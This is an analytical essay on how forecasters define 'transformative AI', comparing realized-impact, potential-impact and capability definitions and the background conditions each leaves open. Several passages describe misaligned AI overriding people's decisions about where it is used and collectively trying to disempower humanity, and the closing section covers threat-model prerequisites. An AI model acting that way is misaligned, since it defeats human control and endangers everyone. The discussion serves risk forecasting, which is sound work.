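Economic statistics could add to the delay. When firms adopt a new general-purpose technology, they spend heavily on training and reorganisation. National accounts record the expense but mostly leave out the skills and methods this creates, so measured productivity is too low at first. Later, those skills and methods help produce goods, but the accounts do not count them as inputs, so measured productivity growth is too high. Syverson calls this pattern the productivity J-curve. With Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, he found that the first phase could last well over a decade for other technologies, with a cumulative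 error of 10% or more.

An error of that size would matter much less for a tenfold acceleration than for today's small one. If the statistics missed 15% of output, the missing amount would be less than one year of growth at 20%. The five-year wait is harder to avoid. A shorter period would give an answer sooner but make a temporary boom more likely to qualify. Even a one-year period would not help a developer decide whether to release a system, because the growth being measured would come after the release.

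## How to write a definition that requires only potential impact

A definition based on potential impact can apply to an AI before anyone releases it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put the word "potential" in their definitions because nobody can be certain in advance whether a type of AI system will bring about a given change. For example, they thought AI surveillance might already be able to irreversibly change how well authoritarian governments can suppress dissent, but that whether it would depended more on politics than on technology.

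Like "may" in Zhang and Dafoe's definition, "potential" could express uncertainty or describe what the AI would do if it were used. A definition that requires only potential impact needs the second meaning, so the writer also has to specify the kind of use.

### Three levels of transformative AI

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed three levels, which differ in how broad and how extreme the change could be:

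| Level | What the AI could change | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Mainly one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | The same aspects, but enough to change measures of human progress and well-being radically, or to reverse trends that seemed irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

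Of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's three levels, only "radically transformative AI" matches what Karnofsky meant by transformative AI. A forecast that uses their labels could therefore come true long before one that uses his. They thought wider use of existing surveillance tools and autonomous weapons could reach the narrow level, and larger language models might plausibly reach the middle one. They expected the radical level to require something more like systems that can do most economically relevant tasks.

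At every level, the change must be "practically irreversible", meaning that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it. Electricity qualifies because getting rid of it now would disrupt health care and trade so badly that many people would die. Racial and gender bias in AI systems does not qualify, on this view, because humanity has made progress against such biases and could make more.

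The test excludes temporary changes but does little to separate large changes from small ones. The QWERTY keyboard, for example, is very hard to replace but did not transform society. These definitions rely mainly on breadth and extremity to identify transformative changes.

### What "could" assumes

None of the three levels specifies how widely people would use the AI or how long they would have to adopt it. Neither does Karnofsky's later definition, from 2021, which *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk* quotes as "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". The same AI might meet this definition if every company reorganised itself around it, but not if companies carried on as before.

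To make "could" precise, a writer has to settle seven background conditions:

- Breadth of use: Would people use the AI everywhere they could, or only where it made a profit?
- Time and effort to adopt: How long would organisations have to rearrange their work around it?
- Cost: How much may the AI cost to run? *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) uses $25 an hour, partly because 20 years of economic growth could make that a much more common wage.
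- Legal permission: Do existing laws apply, or does the definition assume that people may use the AI for anything?
- Other technologies: Can people use only the robots, chips and power stations that already exist? *The Economics of p(doom)* assumes that there is enough energy and hardware to keep either from limiting growth.
- Number of copies: How many copies can run at once? A single copy can show that an AI is able to write emails, but it could not replace everyone who writes them.
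- Reference world: Into which year's economy does the definition imagine releasing the AI?

Growiec and colleagues use the phrase "if implemented", which addresses how widely the AI is used but leaves most other conditions unspecified. This matters less for their definition than for most, because their definition already requires the AI to do every economically valuable task better than people.

### Three attempts to fix the conditions

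Cotra's tenfold-growth definition, from her 2020 report on forecasting transformative AI, assumes that the software is "used everywhere that it would be economically profitable to use it". This assumption is in brackets and is easy to leave out. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, she summarised transformative AI as software that "makes growth go 10x faster", which requires realized impact.

Cotra returned to defining transformative AI by its potential impact in another interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), where she spoke of systems "capable of causing" the acceleration. She also explained why she assumed profitable use. Developers might keep a powerful system for military advantage instead of selling it, so the growth it could have caused might never happen. She therefore bases her definition on what would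 happen if they sold it in a free market.

The word "profitable" covers several conditions. A company can profit from an AI only if the AI costs less than the alternative, the necessary equipment exists and the savings repay the cost of reorganising. But the word sets no time limit, and it leaves unclear whether legal barriers count. A bank might profit from AI analysts if it could legally use them, but not if it had to pay large fines for doing so. Cotra's mention of a free market suggests ignoring such laws, while the 2020 wording allows either reading.

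Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, published in 2023, counts AI as transformative if it "would precipitate a change comparable to the industrial revolution" when "deployed widely". This definition requires only potential impact, but wide deployment is its only stated condition, and "widely" could mean most large companies or most of the world's workplaces. A footnote also refers to cost, describing scientific research as a task that would probably speed up growth if AI "cheaply automated" it. The definition sets no time limit and does not mention the law.

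Epoch AI's post also describes its model as forecasting when transformative AI "will be deployed", although an AI can meet its definition without being deployed. By contrast, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* requires that the systems exist and "be deployed at scale" by 2043.

Tom Davidson was more specific about adoption in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), where he counted the tasks that AI can "readily" perform. He explains in a footnote that using AI for the task must be profitable and take less than a year of engineering and rearranging workflows. He words the time condition slightly differently in his longer *Takeoff speeds report*, where organisations must be able to make the changes within a year if they prioritise them. AI cannot readily perform a task that would need much more restructuring than that, even if it could perform the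 task in principle.

Davidson also distinguished performing a task from automating it. AI can automate a task only if there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. If people write a billion emails a day, for example, AI must be able to write more than a billion equally useful ones a day. He weighted each task by how much people earned from it in 2020, which fixes the reference world as the 2020 economy. He mostly set aside running costs because he estimated that renting as much computing power as a human brain has would cost about $10 an hour and expected the price to fall.

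The definition "AI that can readily automate half of all cognitive tasks" does not mention any effect on the world. A writer could turn it into a definition that requires only potential impact by calling AI transformative if automating the tasks it can readily automate would be enough to bring about the transition.

### Why capability and impact can grow at different speeds

Davidson needed the word "readily" because he wanted to measure what AI can do separately from what people do with it. He called rapid improvement in AI's abilities "capabilities takeoff" and rapid growth in its effects "impact takeoff". Regulation, for example, could hold back the effects for decades while the abilities kept improving.

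In 2023 his median estimate was that AI would take about 3 years to go from being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. He was very unsure, giving a 10% chance that it would take less than 3 months and a 20% chance of more than 10 years. These figures assume that AI able to perform all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100.

He expected deployment to be slower. If AI was aligned, meaning that it pursued the ends people intended, he thought its actual use would take about 10 years to grow from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%. He gave three reasons. New technologies such as computers and the internet have typically taken decades to noticeably affect economic growth. Workers and organisations that stand to lose from AI would try to block it. People would also be cautious about letting AI make important decisions, even with strong evidence that it was safe.

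Davidson was not confident in this estimate. AI companies might at first prefer to use their best systems for their own research, then suddenly release much more powerful ones. Those systems might also find legitimate ways around the barriers, such as persuading regulators that wider use would cure diseases. For misaligned AI, he instead expected impact to grow faster than capability, because such systems could override people's decisions about where to use them.

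Suppose that in 2030 AI can readily automate 20% of tasks and organisations immediately use it for all of them. By Davidson's central estimates, AI could readily automate every task by 2033, but people would not be using it for 95% of tasks until about 2040. A forecaster whose definition requires only potential impact might therefore give 2033 as the date of transformative AI, while one whose definition requires realized impact might give 2040, even though they agree about everything that will happen.

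"Readily" allows only one year for deployment and assumes that organisations make the change a priority. Davidson expected deployment to take ten years because he did not expect all of them to do so. A definition that requires only potential impact often depends on assumptions like this about how people could behave, rather than how the writer thinks they will.

Both estimates are more than three years old. When Davidson made them, he thought AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, because the market for AI was worth only $10 billion to $100 billion a year.

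### How the three definitions judge one system

Suppose a company builds a system that can do all remote office work at half the cost of human workers. Organisations need two years to integrate it. The law bars it from medicine and finance, and it has no robots to control.

Under Cotra's definition, the low cost makes the system profitable in most offices, and the two-year delay does not matter because she set no time limit. The difficult part is estimating how much growth the system would cause. Open Philanthropy's summary of Davidson's report includes a simple model that can help. If AI automates a share x of all tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, so output is multiplied by at least:

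1/(1 − x)

Output could rise further because there could be many more AI workers than there were human ones. But the tasks that only people can do would still limit the economy. With Davidson's best guess about how strong this limit is, unlimited AI workers would multiply output by at most:

1/(1 − x)³

Suppose remote office work makes up 30% of all tasks by value, or 20% without medicine and finance. Cotra's definition requires growth of about 20% a year, which would make the economy 2.5 times as large after five years. If the system can do 30% of tasks, output in the model grows to between 1.4 and 2.9 times its original level, so the system might pass. If it can do only 20%, the range is 1.25 to 1.95. Even with ordinary growth of 2% a year added, the economy would be at most 2.2 times as large after five years, so the system would fail. The result could therefore depend on whether "everywhere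 profitable" includes illegal uses.

This calculation is rough, partly because the simple model leaves out machines and buildings, which could hold growth back further. In the fuller versions of his model, Davidson guessed that even unlimited AI able to do all cognitive work would raise output only about four to six times without more physical capital. The calculation also leaves out any new technology the system might help invent, which could raise growth. Cotra was more optimistic about this kind of AI, and said in the 2021 interview that a virtual worker able to do remote jobs about as well, cheaply and quickly as a person would be transformative.

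Epoch AI's definition is easier to meet because it does not specify a growth rate. Companies could use the system widely even if hospitals and banks could not. The system could also do much scientific work, such as reading papers and analysing data, but not run physical experiments. It would probably meet the definition, but someone who thought its impact would be much smaller than that of the industrial revolution could reasonably disagree.

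The system fails the potential version based on Davidson's "readily" because integration takes two years. If organisations could integrate it in 11 months by making that a priority, it could count, though its work would be no better. It still could not do every cognitive task in Davidson's sense, because he included the thinking in physical jobs, such as a plumber's second-to-second decisions.

| Feature of the system | Cotra | Epoch AI | Based on Davidson's "readily" |
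|---|---|---|---|
| Half the human cost | Makes most office uses profitable | Fits the footnote about cheap automation | Helps to make adoption profitable |
| Two years to integrate | No effect | No effect | Rules it out |
| Ban in medicine and finance | Could decide the result | Probably little effect | Unclear |
| No robots | Limits growth | Limits the size of the change | Excludes the thinking in physical jobs |
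| Result | Might pass if the definition ignores the ban | Probably passes | Fails |

The description of the system also leaves out how many copies the company can run. The system might cost half as much as a human worker while it has a few thousand customers, but more if every office in the world wanted it. Davidson noted that heavy demand for AI chips could push the price of computing back up. A definition with a cost condition should therefore specify whether the cost applies to the first copy or to enough copies for everyone who would use them.

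### Unlimited time and help

If a definition doesn't limit how long a technology may take to have its impact or what else it may rely on, almost any general technology can meet it. Even Heron's steam engine could have led to the industrial revolution, given some 1,700 years of improvements plus factories and railways, but it would be strange to call it transformative in antiquity.

AI raises the same problem because one system can help build the next. In the 2022 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Cotra suggested that an AI limited to software engineering might be enough to start transformative change, since it could speed up AI research. This is a good reason to count a system that would quickly produce a much more powerful successor. But without a limit, the same reasoning would also count an older coding assistant that helped thousands of engineers build the software engineering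 AI over many years.

A definition that requires only potential impact can set a deadline for that impact and restrict what other technology people may use. One reasonable rule allows only technology that exists when the AI is released and anything the AI itself develops. This rule still includes Karnofsky's case of an AI that transforms the world through science, but it excludes systems that would need someone else to make the important discoveries.

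The best time limit depends on the definition's purpose. Davidson's one-year limit is useful for measuring capability because it excludes tasks that AI could do only after a long reorganisation. For economic impact it seems too strict, since an office system that took two years to install could still change the world a great deal. A limit of five or ten years would allow for normal delays but still exclude a technology that needs a century of further invention.

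### A moving reference world

The reference world matters most when a definition measures change relative to current growth. If earlier AI has raised annual growth from 3% to 10%, a tenfold acceleration means 100% growth instead of 30%, so the next system would have to double the economy every year. A system that would easily have qualified before the earlier AI arrived could now fail.

With a moving reference world, AI could transform the economy without any system qualifying. In an example from Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, the time world output takes to double falls from 24 years to 8, then to 2 and then to 1, so annual growth rises from about 3% to 9%, 41% and 100%. Suppose a different generation of AI causes each of the three increases. Growth rises more than thirtyfold overall, but no generation achieves a tenfold acceleration over the rate just before it, since the largest increase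 is less than fivefold. With the original economy as the reference world, the generation that raised growth to 41% would qualify.

If a definition uses words such as "today" or "current", its reference world can change over time without the writer noticing. In 2021 Cotra described a transformative model as one that would double the economy within a couple of years, with growth still accelerating, if somebody "dropped it into the world today". That was clear in an interview, but a definition that people may still be using in 2040 would be better if it named a year.

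A fixed year also has drawbacks. Once AI has transformed the economy, even an unremarkable new system might have been able to transform the economy of 2025, so many products would qualify. Davidson's 2020 weights would also become less representative as new kinds of work appeared. A fixed year therefore best suits forecasts of when the first transformative system will arrive. A regulator who wants to know how much difference the next system will make should compare it with the economy at the time of its release.

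### An example of a complete definition

A definition for forecasting that settles all seven conditions might read: "An AI system is transformative if releasing it into the world economy of 2025, under that year's laws, would raise world economic growth to an average of at least 20% a year for five years, starting within five years of release. Assume that people run as many copies as are profitable, and that they have no technology newer than 2025 except what the system itself develops."

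Under this wording, breadth of use, cost and the number of copies all depend on profit. The office system would have enough time to complete its two-year integration. Its exclusion from medicine and finance would count against it. Robots would help it qualify only if it designed them and people could build enough of them in time. Whether it qualified would depend on an estimate of growth, which economists could still dispute.

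Writers are more likely to need to change the legal condition than any other. Assuming that users follow existing laws is sensible for an economic forecast, because most companies will. Someone assessing what criminals could do with the same system should drop that assumption, and probably the one about profit as well.

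## How to tell whether the potential version has become a capability definition

Once a definition based on potential impact specifies its reference world and every background condition, real-world events can't change whether a system meets it. The result seems to depend only on what the system can do, so the definition might be a capability definition in different words.

### The fixed-system test

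One test is to hold the AI system fixed and change only the world, including its laws, wages, equipment and ways of working. If the same system can meet the definition in one world and fail it in another, the definition depends on more than capability.

Let I(s, w) be the impact that system s would have if people released it into world w under the definition's background conditions, and let T be the smallest impact that counts as transformative. A definition based on potential impact then has this form:

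s is transformative in w if I(s, w) ≥ T

The test is whether there are two worlds, w₁ and w₂, such that I(s, w₁) ≥ T but I(s, w₂) < T. Suppose an AI can design new medicines, and regulators take one year to approve a drug in w₁ but 15 years in w₂. If the definition allows ten years for the impact, the AI might qualify in w₁ but not in w₂, even though the software is identical.

A writer can instead fix the world once and for all by naming a single reference world, w₀:

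s is transformative if I(s, w₀) ≥ T

The condition no longer depends on what happens in the real world. Two systems with the same abilities and running costs will always get the same result, so the definition classifies systems as a capability test would.

| Definition | A change in the world that could matter | What the definition depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's short definition | A law stops anyone from using the AI | The system and the world |
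| "Capable of transforming the economy", with no date | Earlier AI has already transformed the economy | The system and the world |
| Potential impact on the economy of 2025, under that year's laws | None | The system |
| The jobs clause of Karnofsky's longer definition | Wages rise until the AI costs no more than a worker | Mostly the system |
| Better than humans at all economically valuable tasks | Customers start to pay for a new kind of work | The system and the world |

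The wording about all valuable tasks resembles *The Economics of p(doom)*, which describes transformative AI as "capable of outperforming humans in all economically valuable tasks". This is a capability definition, but an AI could stop meeting it if people began paying for something it does badly. Using a fixed list of tasks from a named year would prevent this.

Even when a definition sorts systems as a capability test would, nobody may know which capability test. Suppose a definition requires that AI could double output in the economy of 2025. In the simple model from Davidson's report, unlimited AI workers able to do a share x of all tasks multiply output by 1/(1 − x)³, so the definition requires:

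1/(1 − x)³ ≥ 2, which means x ≥ 1 − 2^(−1/3) ≈ 0.21

In this model, "AI that could double output" picks out the same systems as "AI that can do 21% of tasks". But the power of 3 comes from Davidson's guess about how much the remaining human tasks would limit the economy. If the limit were stronger and the power were 2, the threshold would be 29%. So a writer has to know a good deal about the economy before replacing the impact with a list of abilities.

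### Cotra's chain of stand-ins

Forecasters often replace a definition based on impact with something that is easier to estimate and that they expect to arrive at about the same time. Cotra's 2020 report did this in several steps, most of which she described in her 2021 interview with Filan.

| Definition or stand-in | What it concerns | Why it might differ from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast | Realized impact | |
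| AI that would do so if people used it wherever profitable | Potential impact | People might not use it |
| One trained model that would do so if people used many copies everywhere | Potential impact | Several specialised models might do it together first |
| A virtual worker that does remote jobs about as well, cheaply and quickly as a person | Capability | A less capable model might be enough |
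| The date when developers can afford the computing power to train a transformative model | Cost of training | Developers might lack the right data or training environments |

Filan asked whether a definition with so little detail about the program might make it hard to know what she was forecasting. Cotra agreed that it wasn't concrete, but still thought it was useful for communication because it expressed what Open Philanthropy cared about without starting arguments over whether the AI would be a single program or have feelings. But to make a forecast, she needed something whose cost she could estimate.

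The virtual worker met that need because a human worker has a brain, and researchers can estimate how much computing power would match one. Cotra's central figure was 10^15 operations per second. She assumed that a transformative model built in 2020 would need about ten times as much, mainly because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. She then estimated how much computation it would take to train such a model. Three of her six methods gave between about 10^31 and 10^38 operations, and her full range covered about 22 orders of magnitude.

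Once a virtual worker stands in for transformative AI, the definition no longer depends on economic impact. Cotra believed that such a worker would be transformative, and called it "sufficient if not quite necessary", but it would have the same abilities in an economy where nobody hired it. The date when training one becomes affordable depends on chip prices and developers' budgets, not on whether hospitals and factories adopt the AI.

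Cotra called this date a "proxy" and explained why it might be too early or too late. The reasons she gave Filan, about specialised models and missing data, concern when developers could build the AI, not how long the economy would take to respond.

Later readers can lose sight of the original definition. In his 2026 essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes Cotra's main result as "an AGI timeline centered around the 2050s". He explains that she and Davidson expected effective computing power, which combines more chips with better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Davidson's model gave a median date of 2043 for AGI, and 2030 when John Crox reran it with updated figures.

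That correction moved the date by 13 years without any new information about how quickly organisations adopt AI. Someone who read 2030 as a forecast of transformative AI in Cotra's original sense would expect world growth to rise tenfold around then. The updated computing power figures alone do not show that it will.

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that participants in a forecasting tournament gave later dates for transformative AI than Cotra's model produced from their own estimates of its inputs. The model uses affordable training as a stand-in for transformative AI. Unless the participants were inconsistent, they did not think the two would arrive together. They might have expected slow adoption, or doubted that affordable computing power would be enough to create the AI.

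### Karnofsky's automated research and the economists' geniuses

In *Forecasting transformative AI: the "biological anchors" method in a nutshell*, his 2021 summary of Cotra's report, Karnofsky moved from a potential-impact definition to a capability definition within two sentences. He first defined transformative AI as "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". He then said he would focus on what he called PASTA, meaning AI systems that can "automate all of the human activities needed to speed up" science and technology.

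PASTA resembles the science clause in Karnofsky's 2016 definition, but that clause also required people to credit something the AI invented with driving a transition. An AI could count as PASTA before its discoveries had changed anything. When Karnofsky gave a chance of about 50% that transformative AI would arrive by 2055, he relied on a calculation of when developers could afford to train a model to do the hardest tasks humans do.

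Because of the word "needed", whether an AI meets the definition still depends partly on conditions in the world. If drug trials take ten years, running them faster may be one of the activities needed to speed up medicine, in which case an AI that only proposes drugs would not qualify. The same AI might qualify if trials took a month.

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, kept Karnofsky's phrase about a different future and added "via an explosion in science and technology R&D". Her definition specifies how the change would happen but still requires that the AI could cause it, so an AI that automated research but could not change the world much would not meet it.

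Economists changed how they used "transformative AI" between a research agenda and a conference. In their 2024 draft agenda, Brynjolfsson and colleagues adopted Karnofsky's short definition and added that the transition would be much faster than earlier ones. They explained that the term emphasises outcomes, whereas AGI emphasises the technology. They also listed possible signs of transformative AI. Some were based on capability, such as a system able to do everything a remote worker can, and others on output, such as growth of at least 30% a year.

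By their September 2025 conference, the same three economists were using the term for the technology they asked contributors to imagine. "We're calling it Transformative AI," Brynjolfsson told them. He described it as a "country of geniuses." Agrawal and colleagues explain in a footnote that this means millions of systems, each at least as good as the world's brightest people in nearly every cognitive field and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

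This is a capability definition, so the contributors had to work out the effects. In one chapter, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb conclude that firms would at first underuse the geniuses, because managers are slow to change workflows and most workflows avoid the unusual problems that geniuses are best at solving. Once firms redesign the work, they benefit more from the same AI. In the notation above, s stays fixed while w changes and I(s, w) grows.

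In another chapter, Athey and Morton find that AI could leave countries that import it worse off even if it raises productivity, because monopoly suppliers could take much of the gain. The size and direction of the impact therefore depend partly on who sells the AI.

The drawback is that the terminology is awkward, since a contributor could conclude without contradiction that "transformative AI" would not transform the economy.

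### Is potential impact just capability?

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson measures the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He says this measure is "about capabilities, not impact" because the AI does not have to be doing the tasks.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) make a similar choice for AGI in *Position: Levels of AGI*, where one of their six principles for a good definition is "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". They wanted to keep legal, social and ethical obstacles from determining whether a system counts as AGI. A demonstration is enough to meet a definition that requires only the capability to replace a certain amount of human labour, whereas a definition that requires AI to have replaced that labour can't be met without putting a system to work.

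"Levels of AGI" treats effects on society as a possible consequence. At the level it calls "Competent AGI", a system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The paper notes that this level may bring rapid social change, but a system could reach it without causing such change. Dafoe, a co-author, had defined advanced AI in 2018 by the radical changes it could lead to.

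A car's fuel economy rating assumes a certain speed and kind of road, but it is still a fact about the car. Similarly, someone could say that "would transform the economy of 2025" is a fact about an AI, and that the economy of 2025 only supplies the test conditions.

This works only if the definition fixes the conditions, and Davidson's "readily" leaves some of them open. The word requires automation to be profitable, so an AI that had been too expensive could qualify if wages doubled, even if the AI itself had not improved. Davidson also pointed out that it is hard to automate part of a job, because the tasks are entangled and everything is set up for one person who knows the whole context. A firm that had already separated the tasks might hand some to an AI within Davidson's one-year limit, while another firm could not. His measure therefore depends on more than capability unless the definition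 also fixes wages and how work is organised.

A more general objection is that whether an AI is better than people at most work depends on the world as well as on the AI. OpenAI's charter, which Morris and colleagues discuss, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A judge's work, for example, includes passing sentence. If the law allows only people to do this, an AI cannot outperform judges at their work, however good its legal reasoning is. Many jobs similarly depend on permission, equipment or the trust of colleagues, which a developer cannot build into a model.

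Morris and colleagues agree that OpenAI's wording seems to require deployment, but see this as a weakness to remove. They would separate the ability to do the job from the legal barrier to using it. This separation is reasonable for drafting a judgment, which an AI can do in a test, but less convincing for passing a binding sentence, since no test of the AI alone could show that ability.

It may also be impossible to know whether an AI can do most work until organisations have tried it widely, because laboratory tests may leave out complications that arise in practice. A test may include a tax form, for example, but not the client who forgets to mention a second job. Potential is still different from use, since a glass can be fragile before anyone drops it. But this difficulty weakens one of the main attractions of a capability definition, which is that people expect to be able to check before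 release whether an AI meets it.

The objections show that many definitions specify the state of the world less fully than their writers suppose. When a definition does specify it completely, reducing the definition to one about capability seems to identify the right systems. The reduction is less successful at capturing what the definition means, and research on properties such as fragility helps to explain why.

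### Keys, packed glass and the law

Philosophers call fragility a disposition because an object is fragile if it would break under certain conditions, even if those conditions never occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the simplest analysis, which is that an object is disposed to do M in conditions C if and only if it would do M if C occurred. The phrase "would transform the economy if people used it widely" has the same form.

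David Lewis held that two objects have the same dispositions if they are exactly alike internally and subject to the same laws of nature. If this is true of every disposition, changing only an AI's surroundings can never change what it is disposed to do, so a potential version that depends on the surroundings does not describe a disposition of the AI.

Jennifer McKitrick argued that a thing's powers can depend on something outside it. In an example she took from Sydney Shoemaker, a key can open a particular front door until someone changes the lock, even though the key keeps its shape. She also gave the example of a city that stops being vulnerable to air attack once it has a perfect defence system beyond its borders. In the same way, an AI able to transform today's economy could lose that power if a competitor transformed the economy first.

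George Molnar responded that the key's real disposition is to open locks of a certain type, and that it keeps this disposition when someone changes the lock. In *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, Park (2017) argues that the key even keeps its disposition to open the original door, because it would open that door if someone put the old lock back.

Molnar's response corresponds to naming a reference world. An AI that could transform an economy like that of 2025 still has that power in 2040, even if no such economy exists then. Park's response is harder to use in a definition of transformative AI. Almost any system could transform the economy if people first changed it enough, so the writer would still have to say which changes to allow.

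In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis noted that dispositions can come in pairs, where two things are disposed to respond to each other and produce a result together. For example, sugar's disposition to dissolve in water is paired with water's disposition to dissolve sugar. Similarly, an AI's potential to transform an economy is paired with the economy's potential to be transformed by that AI. Forecasters need evidence about both the AI and the economy, but a benchmark score is evidence only about the AI.

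The law adds a different kind of case, similar to that of a fragile glass wrapped in packing material. The glass would not break if struck, so the simplest analysis implies that it is not disposed to break when struck. Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird thought this was wrong because the glass keeps its disposition, and the packing only "masks" it by blocking the effect.

A ban on AI in hospitals works like packing around a fragile glass, because it blocks some effects of the system's abilities without changing the abilities themselves. C. B. Martin described a different kind of interference, in which a device cuts the power to a live wire just before anything touches it, so the wire itself changes. A developer who removed a skill from a model whenever people began to use that skill widely would be doing something similar. A capability test would give the same result before and after a ban,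 but a different result after the developer removed the skill.

Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis. They say that the wrapped glass is not disposed to break when struck, but is disposed to break when struck without packing. The disagreement suggests two ways to write the legal condition:

- The AI would transform the economy if people used it wherever existing law allows.
- The AI would transform the economy if people used it without legal restrictions.

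Two people who disagree about whether a system is "transformative" may find that they agree about everything else once each states the legal condition.

The version without restrictions is more useful to a regulator deciding whether to lift a ban. If the definition assumed that the ban stayed in place, the AI might count as unable to transform the economy only because of the ban under review.

The encyclopedia also describes a case from Lewis in which the effect occurs without the disposition. A person who hates styrofoam tears a styrofoam dish apart whenever he hears someone strike it. The dish would break if struck, but it is not fragile. Similarly, a mediocre AI might alarm rival governments so much that they start a war, and the war might remake the world economy. The AI would have set off a transition that had little to do with its abilities.

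Lewis solved this by requiring that the break happen through a direct and standard process. Cotra's phrase about an explosion in research and development similarly restricts how transformative AI can have its impact. To avoid limiting the route to science, a writer could instead require that the impact come mainly from work the AI does.

### What a stand-in leaves out and how to declare it

Glass objects can be fragile for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions irregular atomic structure and weak bonds between molecules as possible causes of fragility. "Fragile" applies to anything that breaks easily, whatever the reason, so it does not mean having either of these properties.

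A definition based on potential impact includes both of Karnofsky's routes to a transition, through most jobs or through science alone, and any route nobody has thought of yet. If a forecaster replaces that definition with "a virtual remote worker", an AI that transforms the world by designing materials may not count as transformative.

A stand-in also prevents new economic evidence from changing which systems qualify. In the earlier example, an AI that can do 25% of tasks could multiply output by about 2.4 if the power in the formula is 3, but by only about 1.8 if it is 2. If economists discover that 2 is the better figure, the system no longer meets the definition that requires AI to be able to double output. It still meets the stand-in, "AI that can do 21% of tasks", even though 21% no longer corresponds to doubling output.

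A capability definition also makes a common disagreement harder to describe. In *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy…*, an 80,000 Hours interview from 2026, Cotra observed that many people are losing interest in whether AGI arrives soon, because they expect the next 25 or 50 years to resemble the last. She sees a good chance that the world of 2050 will look "as different from today as today does from the hunter-gatherer era". Both sides could expect AGI in the same year, so if "transformative AI" is just another name for AGI, they need a new term for what they disagree about.

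An economic model can sometimes make a stand-in unnecessary. In the model that Korinek and colleagues built and Anthropic published, the share of tasks that AI can affect is an assumption and the change in the economy is a result, so a reader can reject the result without redefining the technology.

When a stand-in is necessary, the writer should state four things: the original definition, the stand-in, the assumption that connects them, and the reasons one might arrive before the other. A declaration based on Cotra's approach might read:

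"The date below is when developers could first afford to train an AI that does any remote job as well, cheaply and quickly as a person. It is a proxy for the arrival of AI that could raise world growth tenfold if people used it wherever it was profitable in the 2025 economy. The forecast assumes that an AI able to do any remote job would be enough to raise growth that much. Transformative AI could arrive earlier if specialised systems could together raise growth as much, or later if developers lack training data. The date does not include the time organisations would need to adopt the AI."

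The stand-in should also have its own name, as PASTA does, and that name should appear wherever the results do. Karnofsky reproduced a chart from Cotra's report in his summary and told readers they could roughly read it as the probability of developing transformative AI by each year, though the report had "some additional nuance". People often copy a chart without the text around it, so a label such as "probability that training a transformative model is affordable" would show readers that affordability is standing in for development.

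## How to state what a misaligned system must be able to do

A poor proxy does more harm in a threat model than in a forecast. If "can do any remote job" turns out to be a poor proxy for transformative AI, a forecast based on it is off by a few years. But a developer that wrongly assumes a system isn't dangerous because it isn't yet transformative may release one that can cause a catastrophe.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) deliberately avoided defining dangerous AI as transformative AI. He agreed that AI progress that disempowered all of humanity would be transformative in Karnofsky's 2016 sense. But he wanted to forecast that transition, so it was "the result, not the cause". He added that AI could disempower people without any particular rate of economic growth.

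### Four requirements for a prerequisite

A prerequisite can concern either a system or its situation. To specify what the system must be able to do, a usable prerequisite has to meet four requirements:

1. It names abilities, so that testers know what to look for.
2. It holds before the harm occurs.
3. It is necessary or sufficient for a step in the threat model.
4. Someone can check it in time to act on the answer.

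A developer can rule out a step by showing that the system lacks an ability necessary for it. If the system has an ability that is sufficient for the step, it could carry out the step whatever else it lacks, which is a reason to hold back the release. Carlsmith had not heard of a good capability threshold that was both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubted that one existed. He preferred a threshold closer to necessary, even though it would include some systems that posed little threat.

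Most catastrophes could happen in more than one way, so a missing ability may block only one path. Let N(p) be the set of abilities that path p requires, and let A be the set that the system has. The system can follow the path only if:

N(p) ⊆ A

A developer who argues that a system cannot cause a catastrophe because it lacks certain abilities must show that every path to catastrophe, including those nobody has thought of, requires at least one ability the system lacks. If several systems could work together, A must include the abilities of all of them.

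| Requirement | Realized version | Potential version | Explicit list of abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names abilities | No | No | Yes |
| Holds before the harm | Only in some threat models | Yes | Yes |
| Necessary or sufficient for a step | Only where wide use is a step | Rarely | Yes, if the writer derives it from the step |
| Possible to check in time | No | Only by estimating growth | Often, but tests can miss abilities |

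A definition based on realized impact is the least useful for this purpose. World growth of 20% a year could come from robots, new medicines or automated offices, so it shows little about what any one system can do. The definition also might not cover misaligned systems until they were already trying to disempower humanity, and confirming that it covered them would take years longer. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson suggested that the impact of misaligned AI could jump when the systems first collectively realised that they could disempower humanity, and tried to.

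A definition based on potential impact can apply earlier, because a system can meet it before being deployed. But "would raise growth tenfold" describes an effect without identifying the abilities that would cause it. Economists could also still be arguing about the growth estimate when the developer has to decide whether to release the system.

A list of abilities is a capability definition whose tasks come from a threat model instead of the labour market. A system can have the listed abilities long before it does any harm. Whether the abilities are necessary for that harm depends on how carefully the writer derived them from each step in the threat model.

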